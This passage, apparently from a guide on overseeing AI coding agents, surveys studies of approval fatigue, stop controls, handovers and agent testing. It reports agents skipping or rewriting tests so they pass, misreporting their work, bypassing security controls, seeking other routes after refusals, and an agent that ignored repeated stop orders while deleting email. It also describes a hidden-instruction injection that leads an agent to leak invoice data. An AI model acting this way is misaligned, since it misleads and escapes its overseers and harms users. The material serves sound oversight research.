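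The 30-second limit is a great improvement on 53 minutes, but it covers only the time until somebody answers. A car going 60 miles an hour travels half a mile in that time. The officer must then describe the problem, and the operator must understand the scene and move the car. The phone line had been mandatory for four months when the Waymo car approached the traffic break on Interstate 280, and the officers still had to stop it with their cruisers.

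## Monitoring the work and recognising a breakdown

The officers on Interstate 280 could see the driverless car edging towards a gap they meant to keep closed. A developer rarely gets such a plain sign that a coding agent has misunderstood, because the agent may make hundreds of small changes that each look reasonable. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Watching and reviewing help only if the developer recognises a problem.

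### Four kinds of mismatch

The developer and the agent can differ on the goal, the plan, their roles, or what the agent has already done. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mismatch | Visible symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Asked to "fix the refund page", which shows wrong totals, the agent is making it load faster. | The request didn't say what was wrong with the page. | Ask the agent what result would count as finished. |
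| Plan | The agreed plan covers two files, but the agent has changed nine. | A step failed and the agent improvised, or it lost track of the plan. | Ask which step of the plan its latest change belongs to. |
| Role | The developer asked for suggestions, but the agent is editing the code. | The agent treated an earlier approval as covering this task too. | Compare its latest actions with the role table. |
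| What has been done | The agent reports that all tests pass, but the test log ends before its last edit. | It tested an earlier version and didn't run the tests again. | Run the tests and read the log. |

The developer can reasonably check the agent's goal or plan by asking it. To check what the agent has done, the developer needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as the test log or the version-control system's list of changed files. Asking is a poor check here because whatever made the agent's first report wrong may make its answer wrong too.

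The same symptom can have different causes. If the agent rewrites a test to make it pass, it may have mistaken a passing test for the goal, or it may not have known that it should leave tests alone. Asking the agent what would count as finished helps the developer tell which. A symptom can also be harmless, as when an agent departs from the plan because it found a file the plan left out. The developer can then accept the new plan if it still serves the goal and stays within the agent's role.

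### How often developers step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

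Pushback isn't always a sign of failure. Baumann and colleagues count it as a correction when users change their minds or add information they had left out. The most common type of user kept the same goal and made precise technical corrections, much as an editor might improve a competent draft. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so much of the pushback evidently came in sessions that went fairly well. A language model also decided which messages were pushback. It agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test messages, so the 45.7% figure is approximate.

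The sample is also unusual because it contains only developers who installed a session-logging tool from the company Entire and let it publish their logs in public code repositories. These were early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository. If a developer abandoned the agent's work, the session never entered the data. A team therefore can't use these rates as a target for its own developers or to work out how many faults users failed to notice.

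### Finished tasks that break expectations

Some developers call this kind of supervision babysitting. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a live-music app with an agent that kept declaring features done. Meiklejohn had to click through each one to find the part that didn't work.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied such complaints systematically in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They looked for cases in which an agent did not carry out a user's task the way the user expected. By this standard, an agent can finish the task and still fail. For example, when one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped.

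The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They first sorted 120 posts describing failures into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the list, and the researchers added six after reviewing its suggestions. A language model applied the resulting 23 categories to every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, about 95% of the failures it flagged were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

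| Group | Share of reported failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Ran on without progress (15.4%), used too many resources (9.1%), stopped too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignored an instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course (11.5%), planned unexpected work (1.8%), failed to adapt to changed circumstances (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreported its actions (10.3%), the state of files or systems (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
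| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Went beyond the task (7.5%), took a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypassed a security control (1.3%), asked needlessly (1.2%), left its role (0.8%), delegated too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounded too certain (3.6%), gave in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattered or apologised too much (1.3%), overrated its own work (0.5%) |
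| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealed data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Satisfied a test or measure without achieving its purpose |

These shares reflect what people chose to post about. To estimate what people experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents. Participants first described a failure from memory, then read scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds and said whether they had experienced each. The failures they recalled covered only 14 kinds, but after reading the scenarios, participants between them reported experiencing all 23. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it.

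Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure, including bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking, to be the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were estimating how noticeable it would be, not trying to spot it. The survey probably understates how common hard-to-notice failures are, because people can't report failures they never noticed.

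Participants also described how they would work differently after a failure. Clearer instructions were the most common remedy, making up 36% of those proposed. People who had experienced the failure tended to suggest instructions and manual checks, while those who only imagined it more often suggested restricting the agent's permissions. One participant now reads the list of code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

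### Over-reliance and lapses of attention

Over-reliance means accepting a system's incorrect work when a closer check could have revealed the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Looks Fine to Me* by having 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

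Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work often couldn't have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, for example, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

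One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Developers are more likely to think of such a test if they ask what would go wrong if the agent had misunderstood a particular requirement than if they ask whether the code works.

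One success may also be enough to make people less watchful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

Supervising an agent can also narrow a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on pages that included manipulative designs. Overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but increased their mental load and made them focus too narrowly.

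### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests for permission that they stop reading them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

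Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom the company hired for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

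The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. Even with these limitations, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that routine approval is unlikely to be a reliable safeguard.

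In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The high approval rate is therefore not proof of either carelessness or trust. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted.

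*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe, and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 30 minutes to review requests. A careful review takes two minutes and catches 90% of dangerous actions, and a shorter review catches proportionally fewer. Asking less often leaves more time for each request, but lets some dangerous actions through without review.

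| Requests | Time for each | Dangerous actions sent for review | Chance of catching one under review | Dangerous actions caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 15 | 2 minutes | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 60 | 30 seconds | 95% | 22.5% | 21% |
| 300 | 6 seconds | 100% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With these numbers, 15 requests is the best of the four options. Doubling the reviewing time to an hour would raise the result for 60 requests only to 43%. The best number in practice depends on how well the agent's software picks out dangerous actions. If it does this badly, the operator won't see those actions when the agent asks less often.

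### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these lapses are a predictable result of how companies build and deploy agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, and that person is usually trying to get their own work done at the same time.
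2. Under this load, people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or any code that passes its tests.
3. Because the agent does most of the work, people get less practice and lose track of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. The researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
4. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce work that tired people will approve.

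The experiments support the claims about overload and shortcuts. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often relied on passing checks, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But oversight can improve with practice. After participants in the programming study saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks exposed the defect.

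SWE-chat also gives some reason to doubt that users become passive. Rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. However, that code introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code from sessions in which people wrote everything. Weaker review, the agent's own coding, or both may explain the difference.

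The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. The experiments with coding agents were too short to measure such a loss, so the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of automation, general use of AI and developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

They also reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. They agree that better tools would help, but say that tools can't make up for exhausting sessions or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The programming study fits the point about expertise. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI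 agents made no measurable difference. A team should therefore choose a reviewer who knows the payments program over one who only knows the agent.

### Fewer and better-timed approvals

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate when an agent should pause for confirmation, based on the chance of an error at each step and the time it takes to confirm the work, find an error and redo what followed. Even a fairly reliable agent may need such pauses in a long task. For example, an agent with an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right completes all eight correctly only 34% of the time (0.875⁸).

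The researchers had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played *Overcooked*. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated pauses and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine participants preferred the pauses. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task take 4.5% longer when the error came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so pauses would probably save less time with a more reliable agent and might even make tasks take longer.

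Zhou and colleagues considered only time in their calculation, so it shouldn't override the role table's limits on irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only after the agent has proved reliable.

Software can also screen routine actions. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the company's experiment, and its performance didn't decline over a session. But the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Refusing one command may not be enough, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing, so the developer should say which outcome to avoid, for example "don't change any live payments".

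### Summaries, evidence and thinking first

A request can look harmless on its own and still complete a harmful series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice records into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the developer can recognise the problem only by knowing what went into the report.

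The researchers compared four kinds of approval screen, with 20 volunteers using each. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests. The fullest screen showed the user's original restriction, the exact action and a summary of its consequences, with links to the events behind the summary.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
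|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a linked summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The summaries were always correct, whereas the monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of such violations in a separate test.

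The fullest screen took about twice as long to use as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 300 decisions would take about 2 hours 45 minutes and 15 would take about 8 minutes, so summaries are most practical when the agent asks for few approvals.

Attaching evidence to an agent's claims can help people review finished work. For example, "all tests pass" could link to a test log that the system recorded. Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short replays of the agent's work. This evidence doesn't help if it is unrelated to the likely fault or if the developer misreads it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of displaying an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues report that one display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

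Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people sometimes commit to their own view before seeing the agent's. For example, the developer could work out the correct refund for one awkward payment, then compare it with the agent's result. The developer could also be prompted to state what assumption an approval depends on. These exercises take time, and early evidence suggests that people may like a system less when it discourages over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing the exercises with agents, so the developer should probably save them for a few important decisions.

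They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. For example, a colleague could put a faulty refund calculation in a test copy of the payments program and give the developer a break or another task if they missed it. This measures attention more directly than approval rates do, but it is workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the results to judge the developer's performance.

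## Interrupting, stopping and handing over

Once the developer notices a problem, they have to step in while the coding agent is still working. A message such as "wait" could mean pausing the plan for five minutes, dropping one part of it or abandoning the task. An operator can interrupt an agent in at least five ways, and each requires a different response.

| Interruption | Example | What the agent does with actions in progress | What it reports back |
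|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | "Hold on while I ask finance." | Finishes or safely suspends the current action, starts nothing new and keeps its plan | Where it paused and whether anything is still running |
| Correction | "Round to the nearest cent, not down." | Suspends work that depends on the mistake, redoes it and continues the rest | Which finished work the correction affects |
| Change of goal | "Archive the old refunds instead of converting them." | Suspends everything and drops steps that served only the old goal | A new plan, and what remains of the old work |
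| Stop | "Stop." | Cancels running and queued actions, withdraws requests for approval and waits for a new instruction | What finished, what didn't and what it can't undo |
| Takeover | "I'll do the refunds myself." | Stops touching whatever the person has taken over | A handover note |

Cancelling an action halfway can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 records when the developer stops it. Cancelling puts every record back if the database treats the move as a single unit, but leaves the records split between the old and new locations if the agent is moving them one at a time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the EU's wording, which calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state". The developer should identify that state for each risky step before the agent starts it.

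The agent shouldn't decide for itself that an interruption is over. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts an interrupted agent as safe if it only observes, pauses or cancels work, saves its progress, reports its status and asks whether to resume. An agent fails if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working, even if it faces a deadline or has nearly finished the job.

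### Why a typed "stop" can fail

The email deletion that Huang described happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to tidy her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it messages from her phone. According to Yue's posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), her instruction to wait for approval had worked well on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new material. Yue said the instruction was lost during compaction.

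The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just restated the rule. The agent also wrote the rule into its permanent memory file, which may help with a lost instruction but doesn't explain why three orders to stop had no effect.

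The public accounts don't establish whether the agent's software delayed those orders or whether the model received them and continued anyway. Either is possible when a stop order is sent as an ordinary message. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, which describes the software as of November 2026, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt a running command. If the agent has launched several commands together, the message reaches the model only after all of them finish. The model must then interpret the message and choose to stop. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a plain-language request doesn't confirm that work has stopped.

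GitHub's kit for building agents on its Copilot assistant works similarly. By default, a new message waits until the agent has finished its whole current turn. Developers can choose a faster setting, but a correction still takes effect only after any command already under way finishes.

A stop control outside the model avoids this problem because the surrounding software carries out the stop. The software can block further commands whether or not the model has read the message, much as the officers on Interstate 280 could block a car that may not have recognised them. Killing the processes worked for Yue for the same reason.

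Users can't always tell whether they are sending a stop command or an ordinary request. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was a built-in command, but her messages all contained other words. OpenClaw (2026) then expanded the list of stop commands in version 2026.2.24, adding "do not do that" and "stop openclaw". The release notes don't mention Yue, though one of their examples is "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". All three of her phrases now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, but each has to be the entire message. A user who types "stop deleting my email" would apparently still be sending an ordinary request.

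### What a stop control has to cover

Even a real stop control can leave background processes running. OpenClaw's instructions for ending them are to ask the agent, so stopping them depends on the model again.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the software around a model. After a stop, no new command or request should start, open approval requests should close, and the model should receive an accurate record of what happened. The record must distinguish actions that never ran from those that started but didn't finish. In one fault the paper describes, a stop closed an approval request, and the software reported this to the model as "denied, do not retry". The developer had only stopped the work, but the model would have treated the action as forbidden.

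Such faults can depend on timing, because the stop may arrive just as a command starts. One of the stop tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* failed once in ten runs, and the developers found no cause. They recommend stopping the agent in different phases, such as during a command or while an approval request is open, and repeating the test 30 times in the phases most prone to timing faults. An operator who tries the stop key once therefore learns little about whether it always works. The operator should also be able to stop the agent from wherever they will be, which in Yue's case meant from her phone.

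An agent's reply to a halt command isn't a reliable check that it has stopped. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that scores whether an agent acknowledges a halt separately from whether it obeys, and measures obedience by counting the commands the agent runs afterwards. A developer can count these in the command log.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done outside its own environment, as *The Law of Stop* points out. If the agent has emailed 300 customers about a refund, stopping it prevents further emails but doesn't recall the ones already sent. The developer needs a list of these actions immediately, because somebody may have to write to those customers.

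### Changing the task partway through

A change of instructions is harder for an agent than a stop in one respect, because it has to work out which earlier actions still make sense. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that together had the same meaning as the original. The researchers checked that each message was necessary. There were three kinds:

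- An addition supplied a missing detail.
- A revision corrected a wrong detail.
- A retraction removed an unnecessary requirement.

The researchers first let each agent attempt the initial request alone. They then replayed that attempt and inserted the message 60% of the way through. The agent continued from the pages and forms as it had left them. The table gives success rates for six models released in 2025 and how much more text each wrote when it received an addition than when it didn't.

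| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Extra text after an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 13% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | 3% |

The messages helped. Without them, agents met the user's final wishes in at most 5% of revision tasks, 8% to 13% of addition tasks and 13% to 30% of retraction tasks. Most of the improvement came within about ten actions after the message. If an agent hasn't adjusted to a change by then, the developer will probably do better to stop it and restate the task than to wait.

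An addition changed the average number of actions by less than one, so most of the extra work was writing text, which includes the model's reasoning. The extra work was usually greatest when the agent failed both with and without the message. In those cases, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens (fragments of words) after an addition. After a retraction, every model took fewer actions on average, probably because the extra requirement had kept it searching.

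In one failure, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent received the new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" field, so it compared times for the wrong journey. Similarly, a coding agent might adopt a new rounding rule but report a total calculated under the old one. After a correction, the developer should ask which earlier results the agent has recalculated.

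These success rates don't measure how much harm the interruptions did, because Zou and colleagues didn't report how often the agents succeeded when they had the full request from the start. Some tasks may have been too hard even without interruptions. Newer models may do better, though the agents tested in DeskCraft also struggled with interactive tasks.

Users often change their minds more than once. In another test, the initial request had three faults and the user corrected them one at a time. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no corrections to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek's fell slightly after the third correction, which Zou and colleagues interpret as later information interfering with earlier information. But the fall was only one task out of 165, so it is weak evidence.

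### Editing the same work at once

A person can change the work directly while the agent continues, instead of typing a correction. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, with professional designers and an agent that built web pages in the design program Figma. In the first study, with ten designers, the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own and sometimes reversed them. Designers whose edits were reversed stopped intervening.

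The researchers then built CLEO, an agent that records who made each change and revises its plan when a person's edit conflicts with it or suggests a new direction. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. They worked at the same time as the agent in 34% of turns, gave it new spoken instructions in 27% and stopped it in 7%. The next day, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained their actions.

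The designers communicated partly through what they edited or copied:

| What the designer did | What the agent was meant to do |
|---|---|
| Changed one element as a demonstration | Adopt the edit and make similar changes elsewhere |
| Edited an element while the agent was working on it | Adopt the edit and carry on from there |
| Copied part of the unfinished design for their own use | Carry on, but keep the part they had copied |
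| Duplicated the unfinished design and edited the duplicate | Carry on with the original and leave the duplicate alone |
| Finished a job that the agent hadn't reached | Leave that job alone and continue with the rest |

Designers tended to make edits themselves when showing a change was easier than describing it, such as when adjusting spacing. They tended to stop the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Those who didn't yet know what the agent could do often just watched, even when they noticed a problem. An operator's silence during a first task may therefore mean they are still learning how the agent behaves.

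The same edit can mean different things. A developer who renames a variable in one file may want the agent to rename it everywhere, or may be trying something out. The agent should keep the edit and ask before copying it elsewhere. Several designers in a study by Son and colleagues wanted a more explicit signal, such as dragging the agent's on-screen character towards an element to direct its attention there, or away to make it work elsewhere. The researchers propose such controls but didn't test them. They studied only a few designers using one program, and didn't measure whether simultaneous editing produced better designs than taking turns.

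### Handover in both directions

A handover transfers an unfinished task and the information needed to continue it. When an agent hands a task to a person, it has usually made changes the person hasn't seen. When the person hands the task back, the agent may still be following a plan that the person has since changed.

A minimum handover note covers the goal, the current state, the actions taken, the open decisions and the known risks. Suppose the payments agent is rehearsing the database migration on a copy of the data when the developer takes over, because finance has questioned the rounding rule. The agent could leave this note:

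| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Store every payment in whole cents so that the totals match under finance's rounding rule and the monthly report still runs. |
| Current state | The rehearsal has stopped with 31,200 of 48,000 payments converted. Nothing is running, and the live data is unchanged. |
| Actions taken | Added the new column to the copy. Rounded 140 payments to the nearest cent, because finance chose that rule on Monday. |
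| Open decisions | The head of finance must decide whether refunds follow the same rule. This affects 26 of the 140 payments. |
| Known risks | The conversion script always starts from the first payment, so running it again would overwrite any amounts corrected by hand. |

The developer should check the most important entries against the system, for example by counting the converted payments and confirming that no process is still running. They should also say what they plan to do next. If they write, "I'll correct the 26 refunds and then restart the script", the mistake is obvious before the restart destroys their corrections.

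Suppose finance decides to round refunds down, and the developer changes the script and corrects the 26 refunds by hand. Before handing the task back, the developer should update the same five entries, including the decision and who made it. The agent should then compare the script and data with the state it last recorded, report any differences that the note doesn't explain, and propose its next step. The handover doesn't change the role table, so the agent still can't edit the live data, even though the developer did.

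### How long a person needs to take over

Controlled studies of automated driving give the clearest measurements of how quickly people can resume a task. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control in non-emergency situations. The drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been reading a magazine.

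A driver can take the wheel before understanding the surrounding traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each video, participants marked where the other cars had been and how fast they were going. They placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

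Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A system that treats a takeover as complete when the person touches the controls therefore overestimates how ready they are.

A developer probably needs much longer than a driver to take over, because the state of a program can't be seen at a glance. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmer started editing within a minute of returning to work in only 10% of sessions. The study was observational, and the delays may have included other activities. But the programmers were usually returning to their own work, whereas someone taking over from an agent also has to learn what it changed.

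An agent should request a takeover while the work can still wait. If payments will start failing in ten seconds, the developer can't understand the problem in time, so the agent's software needs an automatic safe response, such as holding new payments in a queue.

### When plans outlive their meaning

A handover note can be accurate on Monday and misleading by Thursday. Lindley and colleagues argue that this is a general problem in long projects, because plans and records persist while the work around them changes. They describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared basis for action, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. Their account draws on three cases:

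- The scientific team that used structured rounds of questions also kept specifications, notes and earlier work in a shared store for people and agents. Team members often settled disagreements in conversation around the screen, but much of that discussion never reached the agent. When they handed over code or analyses, the next person often received the "what" without the "why".
- A machine-learning research team coordinated through regular meetings and written objectives. Between meetings, members believed they were pursuing the same objective while interpreting it differently. Agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.
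- The researchers' own team stored its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a system called the Assembly. Its agents consulted the written goals first, but people's intentions kept changing in discussion. The newer thinking was often somewhere among 186 meeting transcripts, while the goal files stayed the same.

More storage wouldn't have solved the problem in any of these cases. An agent that finds a file labelled "goal" also needs to know whether the goal is still current, whether later work has replaced it and whether the team accepts it. Lindley and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for a decision when people may later need to assess them, but not recording every conversation.

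They also recommend checking a record's status before acting on it when a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people, as in a handover. In the payments migration, the developer could note the rounding rule's date and who chose it, and have the agent confirm the rule with finance before requesting the live release. Confirming it before every harmless test would waste time.

Lindley and colleagues used the three cases to develop this framework, so the cases aren't an independent test of it. The two team studies were small, and the third case concerned the researchers' own work. Nobody has yet introduced the framework to a team and followed what happens, so it isn't known whether these checks prevent enough mistakes to justify the time they take.

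## Testing a person and an agent at their first meeting

A team can test a new pairing before anything important depends on it. For the payments team, the test would have four steps:

1. Measure each side alone. The developer does a set of tasks without the agent, and the agent does them without the developer.
2. Test the agent with held-out partners, meaning agents or scripted users that played no part in its training.
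3. Test it with people who have never used it.
4. Record each person's first session separately from later ones.

The first two steps take little time and can rule out a bad agent before anyone spends an afternoon on it. The colleague's trial on 100 old faults already covers the agent's half of the first step.

Testers often skip the fourth step. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games of *Hanabi* with one agent and four with another. The researchers treated the first game with each agent as practice and left it out of the analysis. This makes sense for measuring settled opinions, but it discards the first meeting. People can improve quickly, as they did over five short episodes in NestRL's user study, so an average over several sessions can hide a bad start.

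### Reading a cross-play table

Suppose a company trains the same coding agent four times, from different random starting points. In each test, one agent edits a program and another tests the changes. These invented scores are the number of faults, out of 100, that each pair fixes:

| | A tests | B tests | C tests | D tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A edits | 94 | 31 | 88 | 13 |
| B edits | 29 | 96 | 35 | 22 |
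| C edits | 90 | 33 | 92 | 17 |
| D edits | 12 | 26 | 24 | 98 |

The diagonal entries, where each agent works with its own copy, average 95, while the other 12 average 35. The 60-point gap suggests that the agents rely heavily on conventions their partners don't share.

The average of 35 also combines two groups of scores. A and C happen to have learned compatible conventions and fix 88 or 90 faults together, while the other ten pairings average about 24. If the company had trained only A and C, it would have concluded that its agents work well with strangers. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores tend to form clusters like this, so a tester needs enough training runs to find every cluster.

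Each agent also appears in six of the 12 entries, so the entries are not independent tests, and one weak agent can lower half of them. Wolski and colleagues avoided this problem in their margins of error by using each agent in only one pairing per version of the program.

### Do separate training runs count as strangers?

The four agents in the table come from the same program. Other-Play is meant for partners whose designers write their programs separately, and those partners could differ in ways that a new random starting point doesn't produce. Wolski and colleagues tested this in *Yokai*, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to *Hanabi*.

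Researchers made 22 versions of Other-Play by varying details such as the type of neural network and how the learning rate changed during training. They trained eight agents with each version, then discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. Among the remaining versions, agents from different training runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). For Other-Play, pairing agents from different runs of one version therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for pairing agents from different versions, and it takes less work.

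The result covers one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one training method. The same team made all 22 versions, which may differ less than programs from companies that each interpreted the method in their own way. The result also doesn't apply to partners that don't use Other-Play. In Siu and colleagues' 2025 tests, an Other-Play agent averaged 23.9 points in *Hanabi* with a copy of itself and 23.0 with agents trained by the same method, but only 16.4 with a mixed pool of other programs.

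### Choosing test partners for the responses they need

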